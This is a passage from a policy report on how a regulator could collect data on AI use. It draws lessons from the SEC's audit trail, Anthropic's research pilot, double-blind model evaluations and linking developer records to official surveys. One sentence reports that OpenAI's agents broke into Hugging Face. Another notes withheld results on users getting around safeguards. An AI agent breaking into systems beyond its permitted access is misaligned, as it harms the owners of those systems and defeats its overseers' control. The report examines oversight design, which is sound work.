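The Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC used for its rules on share trading, is the best-documented example of a standing feed. It began with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share indices lost nearly $1 trillion within minutes before recovering, as CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* recounts. The SEC took months to work out the causes because each part of the market kept its own records in its own format. It proposed the audit trail in May 2010 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges told it in July 2024 that the system was complete.

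In 2016 the SEC estimated that the audit trail would cost $55.8 million a year to run. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) puts the initial 2025 budget at over $248 million, more than four times as much. Building the system had cost over $500 million by mid-2025, according to National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025).

Much of the overrun came from volume. The audit trail's designers expected 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. On these figures, the cost per million records fell from about $3.80 in the plan to $1.60, while the total cost kept rising. An AI feed with a row for every request would risk a similar overrun, because one customer's agents can make thousands of requests an hour. A feed with one row per account per week would grow only with the number of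 accounts. For 100 million accounts, it would add 5.2 billion rows a year, less than a tenth of the audit trail's planned volume for one day.

The exchanges that set the budget also had little reason to keep it down. Each exchange had one vote, and four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes, while the brokers had none. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the overruns on this arrangement. SIFMA represents brokers, who wanted to pay less, but a federal appeals court accepted part of its argument. In July 2025 the court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding order because it let the exchanges pass all their costs to brokers while keeping control of the budget. The court also faulted the SEC for relying on an outdated economic analysis after costs had risen far above its forecast.

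Some SEC officials had expected problems. Commissioner Uyeda voted against the order, and in *Statement On Consolidated Audit Trail Revised Funding Model* (2023) he quoted a complaint that running costs had risen by 73, 27 and 27 percent in three successive years, nearly tripling overall.

The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026 that splits the cost evenly among exchanges, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers. It allows charges to brokers only until March 2028, and a trade group has already challenged it in court. The SEC also approved cost cuts that month. According to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026), the operators may now delete all data more than three years old, and a spending cap applies to future changes. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still almost three times the original estimate.

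In November the SEC proposed to take over the system and pay for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists SIFMA, the trading firm Citadel, and the exchange companies Nasdaq and Cboe among those that had backed congressional funding, and gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. Under the proposal, the SEC would have to defend the budget as well as decide what to collect. Investors would probably still pay, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which usually pass them on, as National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains.

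### Watching everyone to catch a few

Supporters of the audit trail want it mainly for surveillance. Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, described its uses in *CAT Should Be Modified to Cease Collecting Personal Information on Retail Investors* in January 2025. Someone manipulating a share price may spread the trades over several brokers so that no broker sees enough to be suspicious. The audit trail lets regulators tell that seemingly unrelated accounts belong to the same party, even without knowing who it is. The SEC has cited audit-trail data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders. A FINRA subsidiary built and runs the system, so Cook has an interest in keeping it, but he points out that regulators switched off an older system in 2021 and have no substitute for the audit trail.

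Critics object on civil-liberties grounds that the system collected data on millions of people who were not suspected of wrongdoing. From 2022 its customer database held details of every investor who traded US shares or options, including people who only had a retirement account. The American Securities Association, the trade group behind the funding lawsuits, argues that this violated the Fourth Amendment. A class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the audit trail at all. Hackers or officials with a grudge might also misuse the data. The SEC itself has asked for ideas on how to stop a "bad actor" on its staff from monitoring someone for political reasons. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the Trump administration, called for abolishing the system.

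The SEC phased out the requirement to collect personal data. In 2020 it let the operators leave out Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it let them leave out Americans' names, addresses and years of birth too, and in January 2026 it let them delete the personal data they had already stored. Regulators who see suspicious trades now ask the broker for the customer's name. Cook expected this to take a little longer but not to hinder most investigations.

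If Cook is right, the names added little even to surveillance, and the SEC could have avoided years of conflict by leaving them out from the start. But removing them doesn't fully resolve the privacy objection, because a code still links each customer's trades across brokers. The SEC has asked whether collecting trades without names also threatens privacy.

An AI agency should expect the same arguments. A live feed from several developers might reveal an attacker who splits a task among those developers' models. But an economist can wait a month for the data, so cost-benefit analysis alone is a weak reason to build such a feed. If Congress created one for surveillance, it should specify in the law whether economists may use it. The audit trail's rules allow economic analyses. SIFMA had asked the SEC to share the data with outsiders during rulemaking, and the SEC has now asked when it should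 do so.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In the third design, the data stay where they are held, and researchers send their questions there. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) believes is the first of its kind, three outside teams studied how people use Claude but did not see any conversations. The teams were a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

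Each team wrote questions, such as what task the user was working on. Claude read a sample of conversations and answered the questions for each one. Software grouped similar answers, dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts, and counted the rest. The Stanford and Oxford teams each got results from about 250,000 chats on Claude.ai, and METR got results from about as many sessions with the programming tool Claude Code. Stanford found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of its sample, which would matter to an analyst estimating the cost of a restriction.

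All the conversations came from April and May 2026 and from users on Free, Pro or Max plans. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) confirms that the samples left out Team and Enterprise customers and anyone who connects their own software to Claude. An estimate based on these data could therefore be far below a rule's actual cost to businesses.

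Under the agreements, Anthropic could object only to breaches of user privacy, information that would help people break its usage rules, disclosure of confidential business information, and inaccuracy. The teams could publish unflattering findings, but Anthropic's staff decided which results to hand over. They edited or removed 1.9 percent of the groups prepared for Stanford, 3.3 percent for Oxford and 1.8 percent for METR. These groups covered between 3.0 and 4.3 percent of each team's conversations. The staff also dropped all results for one Oxford question because they suspected that its wording had misled Claude. The percentages exclude those results.

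These shares are small, but the gaps aren't random. Among the results about misuse, Anthropic withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards. A regulator measuring how well a safeguard works would especially want those results.

Before publishing the grouped results, Anthropic gave them to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 of Claude credits and two weeks to try to identify someone. The researchers couldn't identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated some of the project's wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The test is good evidence that these tables were safe, but it doesn't cover a file that follows customers over time, which would be easier to attack.

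Accuracy was a harder problem than privacy. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong with every one. Running the same analysis twice produces different groups. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks, but with outside teams, reviewing each attempt for privacy would have taken too long. The teams instead practised on WildChat, the public collection of chats, where they could read the originals. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results when applied to Claude's users, who do less casual and creative writing. Anthropic warns against using the open-ended groups to measure how common a harm is.

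An agency could avoid most of these errors by asking for counts. Ordinary code can total each account's weekly tokens and payments without anyone judging what a conversation was about.

### Why separate samples can't show a change

Each team in the pilot got its own random sample of conversations, and nobody followed the same users over time. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a new Claude model came out, so METR could compare the two periods, but it could not tell whether individual users had changed.

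Suppose experienced programmers save 60 minutes per session with the old model and beginners save 20. Before the release, each group accounts for half of the sessions, so the average saving is 40 minutes. The new model saves nobody any extra time, but its publicity brings in more experienced programmers, who now account for three quarters of the sessions. The average rises to 50 minutes, so the new model appears to save ten more minutes per session. With a panel, the analyst would see that no account's saving had changed.

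People who leave cause a similar problem. If a safeguard drives away a tenth of the chemists, those who left don't appear in the later sample, and the remaining chemists may look satisfied. A sample with a fixed number of conversations also shows only shares of use, so the analyst can't tell whether total use has fallen.

Separate samples are enough when the company introduces a change, such as the payment safeguard described earlier, for a random half of its users. Each sample has to be drawn from everyone assigned to that half, including people who later stopped using the product.

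For changes that reach everyone at once, the company could do the panel calculation itself by running the agency's code. For each sampled account, the code would subtract average use in the six weeks before the change from average use in the six weeks after, counting an account that left as zero. It would report only the average difference for each group of at least fifty accounts, so no individual rows would leave the company. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis if it supported research over time, because the current analysis relies partly on each study having a separate sample.

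### Checking answers that the company calculates

Developers can easily share grouped results, but the agency would find them hard to check. If a developer ran the agency's code on an incomplete file, the tables could still look normal.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, 2026) tested how far extra data can make up for limited access to a model. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internal workings when an auditor wanted to estimate the gap in its average predictions for two groups of people. Internal access mattered most when the auditor wanted to know whether the developer had replaced the model's real response. The tests used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, not customer records. Still, they suggest that an agency can improve an estimate by asking for more records if the data is honest, but that more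 records may not help it detect falsified data.

Inspectors could therefore visit and compare a few hundred raw rows with the bills sent to the customers in those rows. The agency needs a written right to do this. When three outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

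Secure hardware can solve part of the problem by running code in an enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Before sending anything in, each side receives a signed statement of which code the enclave will run. In 2025, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype for testing AI models this way, which they describe in *Attestable Audits*.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which the auditing nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each ran prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call the test double-blind because the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI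 model* describes the software, which ran the test's code only after both sides had approved it. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only public material, including GPT-2, a model from 2019.

According to the summary of the project's technical report in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the technique adds less than 5 percent computing overhead, and the main expense is legal agreements and code review. AVERI had to accept some Google code that it couldn't inspect, and Google's own services verified the signed statement, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. The model also fitted on a single chip, while the largest models need many.

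The Gemini test involved no customer records, but account tables are much smaller than a model, so size shouldn't be an obstacle. An enclave would be most useful for joining files that two organisations can't show each other. For example, a bank could load its fraud cases and a developer its accounts. The code would match them by phone number and release only the number of frauds linked to accounts with a safeguard and the number linked to accounts without one. The enclave could prove that this code ran, but not that either file was complete.

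### Linking company data to official surveys

Developers' records don't cover what happens inside their customers' businesses. An official survey can show whether a firm that lost access to a model delayed orders, hired staff or carried on as usual.

In June 2026 the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, proposed combining the two kinds of evidence. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag recommends more data-sharing agreements between AI companies and statistical agencies, and standardized usage data from the large developers. He also wants the government's Annual Business Survey to include questions about AI every year, and statisticians to link the answers to records of who works for which employer.

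Under such an agreement, a developer might send the Census Bureau a list of its business customers, with each customer's monthly token use and payments. The bureau would find each customer in its register of firms, remove the name and add the survey answers. Because the register covers nearly all employers, analysts could compare heavy users with similar firms that use little or no AI. The developer can't make that comparison alone because it lacks data on firms that never became customers.

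The matching will contain errors because companies trade under several names and some buy AI through a reseller. Suppose heavy users really grow 4 percentage points faster than other firms, but one match in four attaches the usage to the wrong firm. If those wrong firms are ordinary non-users, the measured difference shrinks to about 3 points. The bureau can estimate the error rate by checking a few hundred matches by hand.

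This design is probably the hardest to manipulate. If a firm reports spending $10,000 a month on a developer's models and the developer reports $2,000, somebody can ask why. But Goldschlag's proposal is about jobs and productivity, not the cost of particular rules. A yearly survey would largely miss a nineteen-day withdrawal unless it included a question about it, so an agency should pay for extra questions in one of the more frequent surveys. Under the confidentiality laws described earlier, the agency would usually receive only totals. It would also learn little about private use at home.

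### An order of work

A one-off sample is usually the best way to make a first estimate of what a rule would cost customers. An agency can build up to the sample in small steps and stop if one fails.

The agency should start with common definitions. To test them, it can describe ten imaginary customers and have each developer fill in the form for them. The customers might include a family sharing a subscription, a firm with 500 staff accounts, and an agent that works all night. The test takes only a few hours, and it would show that a definition doesn't work if, for example, one developer reported the firm as a single account and another reported it as 500.

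The next step is to collect a small extract of records from two developers, covering one past change. The most likely problem is that a customer's account code doesn't stay the same. If she gets a new code when she changes plan, she will look like one customer who left and another who joined. One sign of this is matching jumps in departures and arrivals in the same week. An agency that misses it will overestimate how many people a safeguard drove away.

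The agency should then check the extract against billing totals. Suppose 25,000 of 100,000 sampled accounts each paid $20 in a month. Scaled up a thousandfold, those payments come to $500 million. If the developer's billing totals show $600 million from the same kinds of customer, the extract is missing revenue, because chance would rarely explain a gap of more than about $5 million. The developer may have left out purchases through app stores, or recorded yearly subscriptions in a single month. Free accounts have no bills, so the agency has to compare their tokens with the computing power the developer used to serve them.

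Before anyone publishes a table, the agency needs to set minimum group sizes and have outsiders try to get around them, as the Imperial College team did. The subtraction problem described earlier can arise even within one table. In an example from Anthropic, a table covering 100 conversations shows 70 percent with low frustration and 29 percent with medium, so the one conversation left out must be high. Even a total for twenty firms can reveal one firm's spending if that firm accounts for nearly all of it. But hiding too many groups can leave a table unable to answer the question it was made for. If the hidden groups contain a third of all spending, the agency should use broader categories.

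The agency should set a deletion date before it receives the records. It should tie that date to the end of any court challenge, because a judge may want to see the evidence or have the agency reproduce its figure. Any outside team repeating the analysis has to finish before the records are deleted. If an analyst can still rerun the calculation from the records after that, a copy has survived somewhere.

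The agency should expand collection only if the pilot changes the estimate enough to affect its decision. In the thirty-day example, the review had a net benefit of $70 million if each account lost $2 and the review cut the risk by 3 points. If the pilot puts the loss between $1.80 and $2.10, the net benefit is between $60 million and $90 million. The agency would then go ahead as before, having confirmed its guess at little expense, and would have no reason to collect more for this rule. If the pilot puts the loss at $2.80, the review has a net cost of $10 million, which is close enough to zero to justify a larger sample with more developers and more business customers. A standing feed would be worth considering only if repeated samples kept giving different answers. To avoid collecting data out of habit, the agency should write down before the pilot which results would make it stop.
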